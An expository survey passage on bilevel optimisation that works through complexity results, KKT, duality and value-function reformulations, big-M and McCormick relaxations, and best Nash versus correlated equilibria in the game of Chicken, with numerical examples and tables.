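For example, θ = 20/27 is 0.202 in base 3. Then u₁ = 20/27 gives w₁ = 1, u₂ = 2/9 gives w₂ = 0, and u₃ = 2/3 gives w₃ = 1, so the assignment is true, false, true. If θ = 1/2, every wᵢ is 1/2, so θ does not encode an assignment. To rule out such values, the follower also computes the distance of each wᵢ from 1/2, and the leader accepts only a θ for which all these distances are 1/2. Base 3 is useful because when the follower's linear program has a unique best response, that response changes continuously with θ. As uᵢ crosses the middle third of [0, 1], wᵢ can move gradually from 0 to 1, whereas a base-2 digit would have to jump.

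The follower has to do all this by solving a linear program. It sets w₁ = 2(s₁ − t₁), where s₁ and t₁ are non-negative, s₁ is at least 3u₁/2 − 1/2 and t₁ is at least 3u₁/2 − 1. Because the follower wants all the u's, s's and t's to be small, it pushes s₁ and t₁ down to their lower limits, which produces the right digit. But raising s₁ slightly would lower u₂ by four times as much, so a follower that gave every position equal weight would misread the first digit. The objective therefore weights each position far more heavily than the next. Sugishita and Carvalho show that the same weights work for every θ.

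As θ moves from 0 to 1, the follower passes through all 2ⁿ assignments of w₁, …, wₙ, and each needs a different basis. Further follower variables evaluate a logical formula on w₁, …, wₙ, and the leader maximises the result, so the optimal value is 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. To remove the leader's constraints, the proof lets the follower violate them and adds a large penalty to the leader's objective when it does.

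The first version of the paper had a gap in the pessimistic case. The current version closes it by using the leader's objective to break the follower's ties, so any remaining ties give the leader the same objective value. Two other proofs exist. Sugishita and Carvalho mention an independent preprint that appeared after they had submitted theirs, and Ketkov and Prokopyev point out that a 2018 theorem by Disser and Skutella on network flows implies the optimistic result.

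The problem is equally hard if the leader's one variable is a price that enters a single coefficient of the follower's objective, since linear programming duality turns a limit into an objective coefficient. However, the network pricing problem, in which the leader sets tolls on links and travellers choose the cheapest routes, can be solved in polynomial time when the number of tolls is fixed. A problem with one leader variable is also easy when the two objectives are exact opposites and the leader's constraints do not involve y, because the leader's cost is then concave and only the two ends of the variable's range need checking.

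### Finding a local optimum with one leader variable

Prokopyev and Ralphs proved that even getting close to a local optimum of a bilevel linear program is NP-hard in general. If the leader has only one variable, θ, between 0 and 1, this takes polynomial time. Two linear programs give the leader's value for a given θ. The first finds the follower's optimum, and the second picks the follower's tied response that is best for the leader. This value is a continuous, piecewise linear function of θ.

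The algorithm of Sugishita and Carvalho finds a local minimum without listing the function's exponentially many pieces. It first checks the slopes at the two ends of the range. If neither end is a local minimum, the function falls as θ moves inward from either end, so there is a local minimum in between. The algorithm then computes the slopes at the midpoint and keeps a half that has the same property. The kinks all occur at fractions with short numerators and denominators, so after polynomially many halvings the remaining interval can contain only one such fraction, which is the local minimum.

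The answer is not guaranteed to be good. In the tent example with u = 0.7, an algorithm that happens to test the right end first stops there, where y = 0.3 and the leader's cost −x + 3y is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, even though the cost is 0 at the left end.

### When ties go against the leader

Under the pessimistic convention, fixing the number of follower constraints still makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but fixing the number of follower variables does not. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard when the follower has only three variables, which may be positive or negative.

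In this construction, the leader chooses x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the coefficients of a parabola q(t) = a + bt + ct². The parabola must satisfy q(i) ≥ −min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) at each whole number i from 1 to n. The follower has no preference among the parabolas that do, so all of them are best responses. The leader requires q(k) ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to n.

If xₖ = 0.4, the follower may choose q(t) = −0.4 + (t − k)², which is negative at k and positive at every other whole number. This choice breaks the leader's constraint for k. A pessimistic leader has to allow for it, and so can use only the values 0 and 1. An optimistic leader assumes that q is zero everywhere, and so can use any fractions.

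Suppose each node of a graph has one of the variables, xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of linked nodes, and the leader maximises the sum of the xᵢ. The optimistic problem is then a linear program. The pessimistic problem is to find the largest set of nodes with no links between them, which is strongly NP-hard. On a triangle, the optimistic leader sets each variable to 1/2 and gets 3/2, while the pessimistic leader gets 1.

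The follower has few bases here, but each leader constraint has its own worst case among the follower's tied responses. We have to choose a basis for each constraint, and the numbers of choices multiply. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if the number of leader constraints that involve y is also fixed. This difficulty does not arise when the follower has few constraints, because x then affects the follower only through a few numbers, one per constraint. The algorithm divides the space of these numbers and the follower's optimal value into polynomially many cells, and within each cell the same bases are valid for all the leader's constraints.

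Ketkov and Prokopyev thereby correct Deng, whose analysis was meant to cover both conventions. Their results complete the following table for bilevel linear programs. The last column assumes that the leader's constraints do not involve y.

| Fixed number of | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Exactly opposed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| follower variables | polynomial | strongly NP-hard | polynomial |
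| follower constraints | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| leader variables | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| leader constraints | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |

Earlier work showed that the optimistic problem stays NP-hard even if the leader already knows an optimal pessimistic solution, and vice versa. In *On Complexity of Finding Strong-Weak Solutions in Bilevel Linear Programming*, Lagos and Prokopyev study a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour with a fixed probability α and against the leader otherwise. They show that for every α strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is strongly NP-hard even if the leader knows optimal solutions to both the optimistic and pessimistic problems.

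### Integer variables

If the follower's variables must be whole numbers, the problem moves up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains the questions that ask whether some choice makes a quickly checkable condition hold for every possible reply. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, July 2026) extends Jeroslow's completeness result for 0-1 variables to general integer variables, settling a question that had been open for over 40 years. The missing step was to show that a feasible problem always has a feasible solution with short numbers, even if the variables have no upper bounds.

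The paper also determines what happens when some of the dimensions are fixed:

| Fixed number of | Continuous | Non-negative integers | 0-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| leader variables | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| follower variables | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| follower constraints | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
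| all variables | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

A single integer leader variable can again encode a whole truth assignment. Ordinary binary digits are enough this time, because the follower's integer response can jump. If the leader has a fixed number k of variables that must be 0 or 1, there are only 2ᵏ choices to try, so the problem drops to Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems. If the follower has a fixed number of variables, Lenstra's algorithm for integer programs solves its problem in polynomial time. A proposed solution is then easy to check, so the bilevel problem is in NP. Limiting the follower to one constraint does not help if its variables are non-negative integers, because its problem can still be a knapsack problem.

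With an integer follower and a continuous leader, even the optimistic problem can lack a solution. Suppose the follower picks the smallest whole number y that is at least x, and the leader minimises x − y for x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the value is 0. For any positive x the follower picks 1, so the value is x − 1, which approaches −1 as x shrinks but never reaches it. *A parametric integer programming algorithm for bilevel mixed integer programs* gives a method for detecting such cases when the follower has a fixed number of variables.

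### Nonlinear followers

Bilevel problems with continuous variables can also go beyond NP if the follower's objective is not convex. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, prove Σ₂ᵖ-hardness when both objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and the follower's variables lie between 0 and 1. They start from a variant of subset-sum, which asks whether some whole number in a given range is not the total of any subset of the weights. For the weights 3, 5 and 6, the answer is yes for the range 9 to 10, because no subset adds up to 10, and no for the range 8 to 9. The leader names a number, and the follower looks for a subset with that total. Bomze, Horländer and Schmidt (2024), in *Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Quadratic Lower-Level Problems*, show that a non-convex quadratic objective for the follower is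 enough for Σ₂ᵖ-hardness if the leader's variables that enter the follower's problem are integers.

Smoothness does not make the problem easier. Once we have worked out the follower's response, the leader's value depends only on the leader's decision x. Bolte and colleagues prove that this value can be any lower semicontinuous function of x with a closed domain, even if both objectives are infinitely differentiable and there are no constraints. Lower semicontinuous functions may jump, as long as they take the lower value at the jump. Solving smooth bilevel problems is therefore as hard as minimising such functions in general. The same is true of the pessimistic version, except that the function takes the upper value at a jump.

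Convexity alone does not prevent the jumps either. In Salas's example, the follower minimises −xy, which is a linear problem for each x, but the response still jumps at x = 0. If the follower is unconstrained and its objective is smooth and strongly convex in y, it has exactly one best response to each x, and that response varies smoothly with x. Strongly convex means that the objective curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate.

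## Writing the follower's choice as ordinary constraints

Optimisation software works with equations and inequalities, so we have to translate the inner condition into constraints that hold exactly when y is a best response. One decision-maker then chooses x, y and perhaps some extra variables. The three standard translations use the KKT conditions, the equality of primal and dual objectives, and the follower's value function. Because bilevel linear programs are NP-hard, each translation has to contain something non-convex, though in a different place.

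### The KKT conditions

In the tent example, where the follower makes y as large as it can, let λ and μ be the multipliers of the limits y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. We can drop y ≥ 0, since the follower never wants a negative y when x is between 0 and 1. Then y is optimal for a given x exactly when some λ and μ satisfy

- y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x,
- λ ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0 and λ + μ = 1,
- λ(x − y) = 0 and μ(1 − x − y) = 0.

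On the rising slope λ is 1, on the falling slope μ is 1, and at the peak any λ from 0 to 1 is valid.

Only the last line, which contains the complementarity conditions, is non-linear. It requires the product of each slack and its multiplier to be zero, so either the limit binds or its multiplier is zero. The non-negative pairs that satisfy this form two half-lines that meet in a corner, which is not a convex set. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* points out that the KKT equations are also a source of non-convexity when they contain products of the leader's variables with the follower's variables or multipliers.

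If the follower's problem is linear, the KKT conditions always describe its optimal choices exactly. If it is nonlinear, it must be convex in y for each x, because otherwise the conditions can also hold at points that are not optimal. Economists face the same risk when they replace an agent's choice by its first-order condition. The constraints of a nonlinear problem must also satisfy a regularity condition, usually Slater's condition, which requires that for each x some y satisfies every inequality strictly.

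Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*, show what can happen without it. In a one-follower version of one of their examples, the follower chooses y to minimise xy subject to xy² ≤ 0, and the leader minimises (x − 1)² + y² over x ≥ 0. For any positive x the follower has to choose y = 0, so the leader picks x = 1, which gives an objective value of 0. But the KKT conditions require x + 2λxy = 0, which at y = 0 means x = 0. They therefore exclude every positive x, and the solution of the rewritten problem is x = 0, y = 0, with an objective value of 1.

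The bilevel problem and its KKT version can have different local solutions even when their global solutions are the same. If the leader in the tent example, with u = 1, only wants x to be large, the bilevel problem has a single local optimum, x = 1. The KKT version has another at the peak, where x = 1/2, if λ = 1. After any small change λ is still positive, so y must still equal x, and y ≤ 1 − x then keeps x from rising above 1/2. A local solver would stop there. It could move past the peak only if λ were 0 at that point.

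Chaipunya and colleagues prove that, given convexity and Slater's condition, a point that is a local solution of the KKT version for every valid multiplier is also a local solution of the bilevel problem. The condition on multipliers is hard to check when there are infinitely many of them. Under a further regularity condition, checking the corners of the set of multipliers is enough. In the tent, these are λ = 0 and λ = 1.

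### Equal primal and dual objectives

Adding the two complementarity products and using μ = 1 − λ gives

λ(x − y) + μ(1 − x − y) = λx + (1 − λ)(1 − x) − y.

Since λx + (1 − λ)(1 − x) is the follower's dual objective, the sum of the products is the follower's duality gap. Neither product can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when both products are. One equation can then replace both conditions:

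y = 1 − x − λ + 2λx, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1.

The only non-linear term is now λx, a leader variable times a multiplier. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives the general linear case. If the follower minimises d·y subject to Bx + Cy ≥ b, the rewritten problem keeps these constraints, adds the dual constraints Cᵀλ = d and λ ≥ 0, and requires d·y = (b − Bx)·λ. The term (Bx)·λ contains the products of leader variables and multipliers.

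*A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) compares the two forms for a linear follower and finds that they differ only in this one condition. Both forms allow the same combinations of x, y and λ, so both have the false local optimum at the peak.

This rewriting requires the follower's problem to have zero duality gap, which convexity and Slater's condition guarantee. For a non-linear follower, the standard dual objective, the minimum over y of f(x, y) + λ·g(x, y), is hard to use because it often has no explicit formula and can have kinks. Aswani and Ouattara (2016), in *Duality Approach to Bilevel Programs with a Convex Lower Level*, smooth it by restricting the minimisation to a bounded set and, where necessary, adding a small quadratic term.

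Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A novel approach for bilevel programs based on Wolfe duality*, avoid the minimisation altogether. They introduce a second copy z of the follower's variables and require the gradient of f(x, z) + λ·g(x, z) with respect to z to be zero. The follower's optimality then becomes the inequality

f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z) + λ·g(x, z).

Li, Lin and Zhu (2024), in *Solving bilevel programs based on lower-level Mond-Weir duality*, split the Wolfe constraint f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z) + λ·g(x, z) into f(x, y) ≤ f(x, z) and λ·g(x, z) ≥ 0. The split matters when the follower's problem is not convex. In their example, the leader minimises −x − y with x ≤ 1, and the follower minimises y³ + y subject to y ≥ x. The follower always chooses y = x, so the optimal value is −2, which the Mond-Weir version gives correctly. In the Wolfe version, setting x = 0, z = −k and λ = 3k² + 1 makes the right-hand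 side 2k³. For any k ≥ 1 this allows y = k, although the follower would choose 0, so the leader's objective has no lower bound.

### The value function

The value function φ(x) is the best objective value the follower can reach once the leader has chosen x. For the tent, φ(x) = min(x, 1 − x), and y is optimal exactly when it satisfies the follower's limits and y ≥ φ(x). This form has no multipliers, and the follower's problem need not be convex as long as it has an optimum. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) credits Outrata with introducing the idea in 1990 and reports that it preserves both local and global solutions. In the tent, this form removes the false optimum at the peak.

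The non-convexity is now in the inequality y ≥ φ(x), because the region on and above the tent is not convex. More generally, if a follower minimises a function f over a feasible set, and both are convex in x and y together, then φ is convex. The constraint f(x, y) ≤ φ(x) then has convex functions on both sides, so its solutions need not form a convex set, though they do if φ is linear.

The value function also rarely has a formula, and it can have kinks, like the one at the top of the tent. When all the functions are polynomials, we can approximate it by polynomials. *Polynomial Mathematical Programs with Equilibrium Constraints and Semidefinite Programming Relaxations* (Jiao, Lee and Phạm, 2019) computes polynomial upper bounds on the most that the follower could still gain by changing y, and requires these bounds to be at most a small ε. Each step is a semidefinite program, a convex problem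 whose unknown is a matrix without negative eigenvalues. Such programs can search for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. As the degree of the polynomials rises and ε then shrinks to zero, the computed values converge to the true optimum if the follower's largest possible gain varies continuously. This sequence of programs, called the "moment" or "Lasserre" hierarchy, suits small problems, since a polynomial of degree 8 in 10 variables already has 43,758 coefficients.

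### Binary variables and big-M constants

Mixed-integer software can deal with the either-or choices in the KKT version directly. In the method that Fortuny-Amat and McCarl published in 1981, each follower constraint gets a variable z that is 0 or 1, together with the inequalities

slack ≤ M(1 − z) and multiplier ≤ Mz.

If z = 1, the constraint binds, and if z = 0, its multiplier is zero. Everything is now linear except the 0-1 restriction. Choosing M is difficult because it must exceed every value that the slack or the multiplier might need to take. M may differ for slacks and multipliers.

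If M is too small, it cuts off solutions without warning. In the tent with u = 1, the true optimum is −1 at x = 1. The multipliers add up to 1, so if each is bounded by 0.9, both must be positive. Both limits then bind, which leaves only the peak, where the objective value is 1. If the multipliers have the correct bound of 1 but the slacks are bounded by 0.5, x cannot exceed 0.75, and the solver reports an optimal value of 0.

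Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019), in *There's No Free Lunch*, studied how hard it is to check a proposed bound M on the multipliers. M should ideally preserve the bilevel problem's optimal solution, but their theorem concerns a simpler and stricter requirement, that no corner of the follower's dual feasible region has a coordinate above M. An M that meets this requirement is safe, although one that fails may be safe too. Checking the requirement is co-NP-complete, so a single corner above M quickly proves that M fails, but nobody knows a similarly short proof that an M passes. Maximising each multiplier with a linear program usually gives infinity, because the dual region is unbounded in almost all the instances of the standard test sets. A weaker test, covering only multipliers that are optimal for some leader decision, is as hard as the bilevel problem itself.

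Kleinert and colleagues concluded that there is no hope of an efficient general method for verifying or computing a correct M unless P equals NP. Buchheim agrees about verifying but proves that the conclusion about computing is wrong. Once all coefficients are whole numbers, a valid bound for the multipliers is

M = q(1 + r · r! · Wʳ),

where r is the number of the follower's equations, W is the largest coefficient in them, and q is the largest coefficient in the follower's objective. A similar formula bounds the follower's variables. For the tent, r = 2 and W = q = 1, so M = 5, although 1 would be enough.

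Both results can hold because a generous bound is easier to find than a precise one. Checking a particular M means finding out how large the multipliers can get, whereas Buchheim's formula gives a value larger than any they could reach. Similarly, it is hard to find the longest route through a road network that visits no junction twice, but the total length of all the roads is an easy upper limit on that route's length.

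The formula is of little practical use. With ten equations and coefficients up to 10, it gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁸. That number has 19 digits, but solvers usually calculate with about 16. They also accept values of z that are only close to whole numbers. If a solver treats z = 0.000001 as zero and M is 10⁸, a multiplier that should be zero can be as large as 100. Goyal and Richard (2023), in *Globally Solving a Class of Bilevel Programs with Spatial Price Equilibrium Constraints*, avoid M by telling the solver that at most one number in each slack-multiplier pair may be non-zero. The solver then branches on the pairs.

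### McCormick envelopes

The duality version of the tent has just one product, λx. Let u = 0.7, so that x lies between 0 and 0.7 and λ between 0 and 1. A McCormick envelope replaces the product by a new variable w and linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. They come from multiplying out expressions that cannot be negative. For example, (1 − λ)(0.7 − x) ≥ 0 gives λx ≥ x + 0.7λ − 0.7. The full envelope is

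- w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x + 0.7λ − 0.7,
- w ≤ x and w ≤ 0.7λ.

Since y = 1 − x − λ + 2w, the two lower limits on w give

y ≥ 1 − x − λ and y ≥ x + 0.4λ − 0.4.

Adding 0.4 times the first inequality to the second eliminates λ and leaves 1.4y ≥ 0.6x, or y ≥ (3/7)x. The line y = (3/7)x joins (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), the two ends of the leader's part of the tent, so it is the lower edge of the convex hull of the feasible set. The leader's cost −x + 3y is therefore at least (2/7)x, and its minimum is 0 at x = 0. The leader-controls-all relaxation gave −0.7, so the envelope closes the entire relaxation gap.

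The envelope works so well here because the problem is small, with only one product, λx. Over a rectangle, the envelope is the convex hull of the surface w = λx, and y is a linear function of x, λ and w. A linear objective has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. With several products and constraints that link them, an envelope for each product no longer gives the hull of the whole feasible set. In the subset-sum problem with weights 3, 5 and 6 and target 10, each xᵢ runs from 0 to 1, and each envelope gives only yᵢ ≥ 0. The relaxed value is 0, no better than before, while the true value is 1/6.

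A solver can tighten an envelope by splitting the range of a variable and drawing a new envelope on each part. Splitting the tent at x = 1/2 recovers the two slopes exactly. But with n tents, splitting each one brings back the 2ⁿ combinations.

Envelopes also need bounds on the multipliers. In the tent we know that λ is at most 1, but Goyal and Richard found envelopes difficult to use in their problem because its multipliers have no upper bound. An envelope's error can be as large as a quarter of the rectangle's area, which is 0.175 in the tent and would be 175 if λ could reach 1,000.

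Big-M constraints also give a linear relaxation if we let z take fractional values. In the tent with u = 0.7, suppose the bounds on both multipliers and on the slack 1 − x − y are all 1, and let S be the bound on the slack x − y. The constraints then combine to x − y ≤ S(x + y), and the quality of the relaxation depends on S:

| Bound S | Resulting limit on y | Relaxed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | y ≥ (3/7)x | 0 |
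| 0.7 | y ≥ (3/17)x | −0.33 |
| 1 | y ≥ 0 | −0.7 |

All three bounds are valid, and 0.4 is the smallest that keeps every feasible point. A loose constant slows the solver even when the final answer is right, because the solver has to close the remaining gap by branching.

An easily computed inequality can recover part of the loss. In the duality equation y = λx + (1 − λ)(1 − x), x is at least 0 and 1 − x is at least 0.3, so y ≥ 0.3(1 − λ). With S = 0.7, this raises the relaxed value from −0.33 to −0.07. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) uses inequalities of this type to tighten the solver's first relaxation. Each new inequality can tighten the bounds on the leader's terms, so the procedure repeats until they stop improving.

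### Tests on random problems

For larger non-linear problems, many researchers give the rewritten problem to a local solver, which is fast but does not prove that its answer is globally optimal. Li, Lin and Zhu (2025), in *Theoretical and numerical comparison of seven single-level reformulations for bilevel programs*, compared the KKT version with six duality versions on 450 random problems. The leader's problem was always linear. The follower's problem was linear in 150 cases, had a convex quadratic objective in another 150, and had both a convex quadratic objective and a convex quadratic constraint in the rest. The largest problem had 140 follower variables.

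The experiments used the solver in two ways. The direct method solved each version as it stood. The relaxation method solved a series of problems in which the optimality condition could be violated by a small amount t, and reduced t step by step. If the follower's part of the final point was not an optimal response, the leader's decision was fixed and the follower's problem solved again. For each duality version, the table gives the number of problems on which it found a solution at least as good as KKT's, divided by the number on which KKT found one at least as good as the duality version's. The tightened versions also require z to satisfy the follower's equations.

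| Version | Direct method | Relaxation method |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | 1.27 | 4.72 |
| Mond-Weir | 1.30 | 4.77 |
| Extended Mond-Weir | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| Tightened Wolfe | 1.48 | 4.09 |
| Tightened Mond-Weir | 1.50 | 3.40 |
| Tightened extended Mond-Weir | 0.92 | 2.23 |

These ratios count wins, not how much better the solutions were. The running times are less one-sided. With the direct method, KKT was the fastest version in every size group. With the relaxation method, Wolfe averaged 518 seconds and KKT 587 on the largest problems with linear followers. On the largest problems with quadratic constraints, Wolfe averaged 890 seconds and KKT 344.

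The extended Mond-Weir version requires λᵢgᵢ(x, z) ≥ 0 for every constraint separately, which makes its feasible set smaller. In the 2024 paper, it performed far better than the other versions on 150 random linear problems, which led Li and colleagues to suspect that a smaller feasible set improves performance. In the larger test, the extended versions were the weakest of the duality versions, which contradicts this. The authors suggest that the earlier sample was too small, or that the ranking changed because of the new step of re-solving the follower's problem.

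It is not clear why the duality versions do better. Standard algorithms rely on the Mangasarian-Fromovitz regularity condition, which requires a direction in which all the binding inequalities become strict at once. The KKT version never satisfies it, because a slack and a multiplier cannot both be positive when their product must be zero. The 2024 and 2025 papers give examples in which a duality version does satisfy it, but those examples contain cubic functions that are not convex everywhere. With a convex follower, the dual objective never exceeds the primal one, so the inequality that forces them to be equal can never be strict. The condition therefore fails for all seven versions on the 450 test problems and cannot explain the advantage.

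### When duality removes the leader's product

Goyal and Richard report a much larger improvement on a special class of problems. They use a global solver, which gives a proven bound on how far its answer can be from the optimum. The followers are traders in a spatial price equilibrium: wherever goods flow between two places, the price at the destination equals the price at the origin plus the transport cost. Under suitable conditions on the costs, this equilibrium solves a convex optimisation problem, as traffic equilibria do. The leader decides where to build factories and how much to produce, and earns price times quantity. The prices are multipliers of the equilibrium problem, so the leader's objective contains products of multipliers and leader variables.

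In their small example, the leader can ship x units to a market where the price is 20 − x, at a transport cost of 10 + x per unit, and rival suppliers sell nothing. The price at the factory is therefore 10 − 2x. Production costs 0.5 per unit plus a fixed 0.5, so the profit is 9.5x − 2x² − 0.5, which peaks at 10.78 when x = 2.375.

A solver isn't given this formula. In the KKT version, it maximises price times quantity. When it drops the complementarity conditions to get a first relaxation, the price can rise without limit, so the relaxation is unbounded. But the leader's revenue is also a term in the equation that sets the follower's primal and dual objectives equal. Solving that equation for the revenue gives a concave function of the traders' flows, here 10x − 2x², with no product of price and quantity. The complementarity conditions are still part of the problem, but the first relaxation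 now has the value 11.12. The solver finished this version without branching, but needed 31 branching nodes for the KKT version.

Goyal and Richard prove that the bound from this relaxation is never worse than the KKT bound, and that it is finite when transport costs and prices are linear and the flow balances have no constant terms. They tested both versions on 60 random networks with 10 to 40 places and a 600-second limit. The duality version solved all 60 to within 0.01 per cent, each in less than a second, while the KKT version solved 30. On networks with 100 places and up to 9,030 links, the duality version, with a rounding heuristic to find feasible solutions, came within 1 per cent of the optimum in all 20 tests, most of which reached the 20-minute limit.

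## Choosing the best equilibrium of a game

A planner who has no tolls or prizes to set may still care which equilibrium the players reach. The problem is then to find the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The planner maximises over all the players' choices, and the only constraint is the inner condition, that these choices form an equilibrium. This is the optimistic convention, which assumes that the players settle on the best equilibrium. Since the planner is maximising, a relaxation gives an upper bound on that equilibrium's total payoff.

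### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards the same junction, and each can yield or dare. The row driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Aumann (1987) uses this game in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields, for a total of 9. In the third, both drivers randomise. If the column driver yields with probability q, the row driver expects 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from daring, which are equal at q = 2/3. When both drivers yield with this probability, each expects 14/3, so the total is 28/3, or about 9.33, the highest of the three equilibria. The social optimum is for both drivers to yield, for a total of 12, but then either driver would gain by daring.

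Let p be the row driver's probability of yielding. The row driver's expected payoff is

2p + 7q − 3pq.

The product pq is the probability that both drivers yield, since they randomise independently. For a given q, the row driver's best choice is p = 1 if q is below 2/3 and p = 0 if q is above 2/3. Together with the same condition for the column driver, this leaves only the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3) for (p, q). This set is not convex, because it does not contain (1/2, 1/2), the midpoint of the first two points. There, yielding gives 4 and daring gives 3.5, so both drivers would rather yield for certain.

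In a two-player game, the Nash condition is a set of complementarity conditions like those in the KKT version of a bilevel program. Each action either has probability zero or gives the player as much as their best action. If we guess which actions each player uses, the remaining conditions are linear, and so is the total payoff, because all the actions a player uses give that player the same amount. One linear program then finds the equilibrium with the highest total payoff for that guess. But if each player has 10 actions, there are more than a million possible guesses. With three players, products of probabilities remain even after the guess. Nash's original paper contains a three-player game with rational payoffs in which every equilibrium needs irrational probabilities (Farina 2024, *Setting and equilibria*).

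### Why the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given amount. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, showed that the highest total payoff in a Nash equilibrium is hard even to approximate. They turn a logical formula with n variables into a game in which each player can choose a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a fallback action.

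- If both players name literals that do not contradict each other, each gets n − 1. Contradictory literals give each player only n − 4.
- A player who names a variable against a literal gets 0 if the literal is about that variable, and n otherwise.
- A player who names a clause against a literal gets 0 if the literal makes the clause true, and n otherwise.
- The fallback gives n − 1 against any other action, and the other player then gets 0. If both players use the fallback, each gets a small amount ε.
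- All other combinations give each player n − 4.

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula, and both players randomise evenly over its n true literals. Each gets n − 1. A player who switches to naming a variable gets 0 with probability 1/n and n otherwise, which is again n − 1 on average. Naming a clause gives no more than that, because at least one of the n literals makes the clause true. So this is an equilibrium. If the assignment instead leaves a clause false, a player can get n by naming that clause, so randomising over the assignment's true literals is not an equilibrium.

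Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium is for both players to use the fallback. The best Nash total is therefore 2n − 2 if the formula can be satisfied and 2ε if it cannot. Since ε can be as small as we like, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total unless P equals NP. The social optimum is 2n − 2 in either case, so deciding whether any equilibrium attains it is also NP-hard.

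In some settings, every equilibrium is guaranteed to be reasonably good. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, study auctions in which automated bidders must earn a minimum return on what they spend. The price of anarchy in these auctions is at most 2, so any equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. They prove that for any constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 2 − δ of the best equilibrium's.

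### A mediator who recommends actions

The planner's problem becomes much easier if a mediator can coordinate the players. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known lottery and privately tells each player which action to take. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

Let μ(s, t) be the probability that the mediator recommends action s to a player and the combination t to everyone else, and let u(s, t) be that player's payoff. Obeying is optimal if, for every action s and every alternative s′,

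Σₜ μ(s, t) · [u(s, t) − u(s′, t)] ≥ 0.

The payoffs are known and only the probabilities μ are unknown, so these inequalities and the total payoff are both linear in μ. A single linear program therefore finds the best correlated equilibrium, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequalities. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so μ(s, t) is the probability of s times the probability of t, and a player's recommended action reveals nothing about the others' actions. A player uses s only if it is a best response, so switching to s′ cannot help. Conversely, a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent is a Nash equilibrium. The linear program therefore drops only the requirement of independence, which makes it a convex relaxation of the search for the best Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Korzhyk's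 commitment program has the same form but imposes the inequalities only on the follower.

In Chicken, let a be the probability that both drivers yield, b that only the column driver dares, c that only the row driver dares, and d that both dare. The four inequalities are

- 2b ≥ a and 2c ≥ a, for a driver told to yield,
- c ≥ 2d and b ≥ 2d, for a driver told to dare.

The total payoff is 12a + 9b + 9c. Adding the first two inequalities gives b + c ≥ a, and since the probabilities add up to 1, a is at most 1/2. The total equals 9(a + b + c) + 3a, so it is at most 9 + 3/2 = 10.5. The mediator reaches this bound with a = 1/2 and b = c = 1/4.

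| Lottery | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss over who dares | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 9 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 9.33 |
| Aumann's example | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Social optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Independence adds one more equation, ad = bc. The best correlated equilibrium violates it, since ad is 0 and bc is 1/16. The leader-controls-all relaxation, which also drops the incentive inequalities, has the value 12, about 2.67 above the best Nash total. The correlated relaxation is about 1.17 above that total.

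### What the gap means

If a trusted mediator exists, 10.5 is the answer to the planner's actual problem, because the drivers can reach it without anyone forcing them. Without one, 10.5 is only an upper bound on what the drivers can achieve.

The mediator must also keep the recommendations private. A driver who is told to yield thinks the other will yield with probability 2/3, so is willing to obey. If the driver could see that the other had also been told to yield, they would get 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. A public signal, such as a coin toss that everyone sees, only lets the players switch between Nash equilibria, so it cannot raise the total above 28/3.

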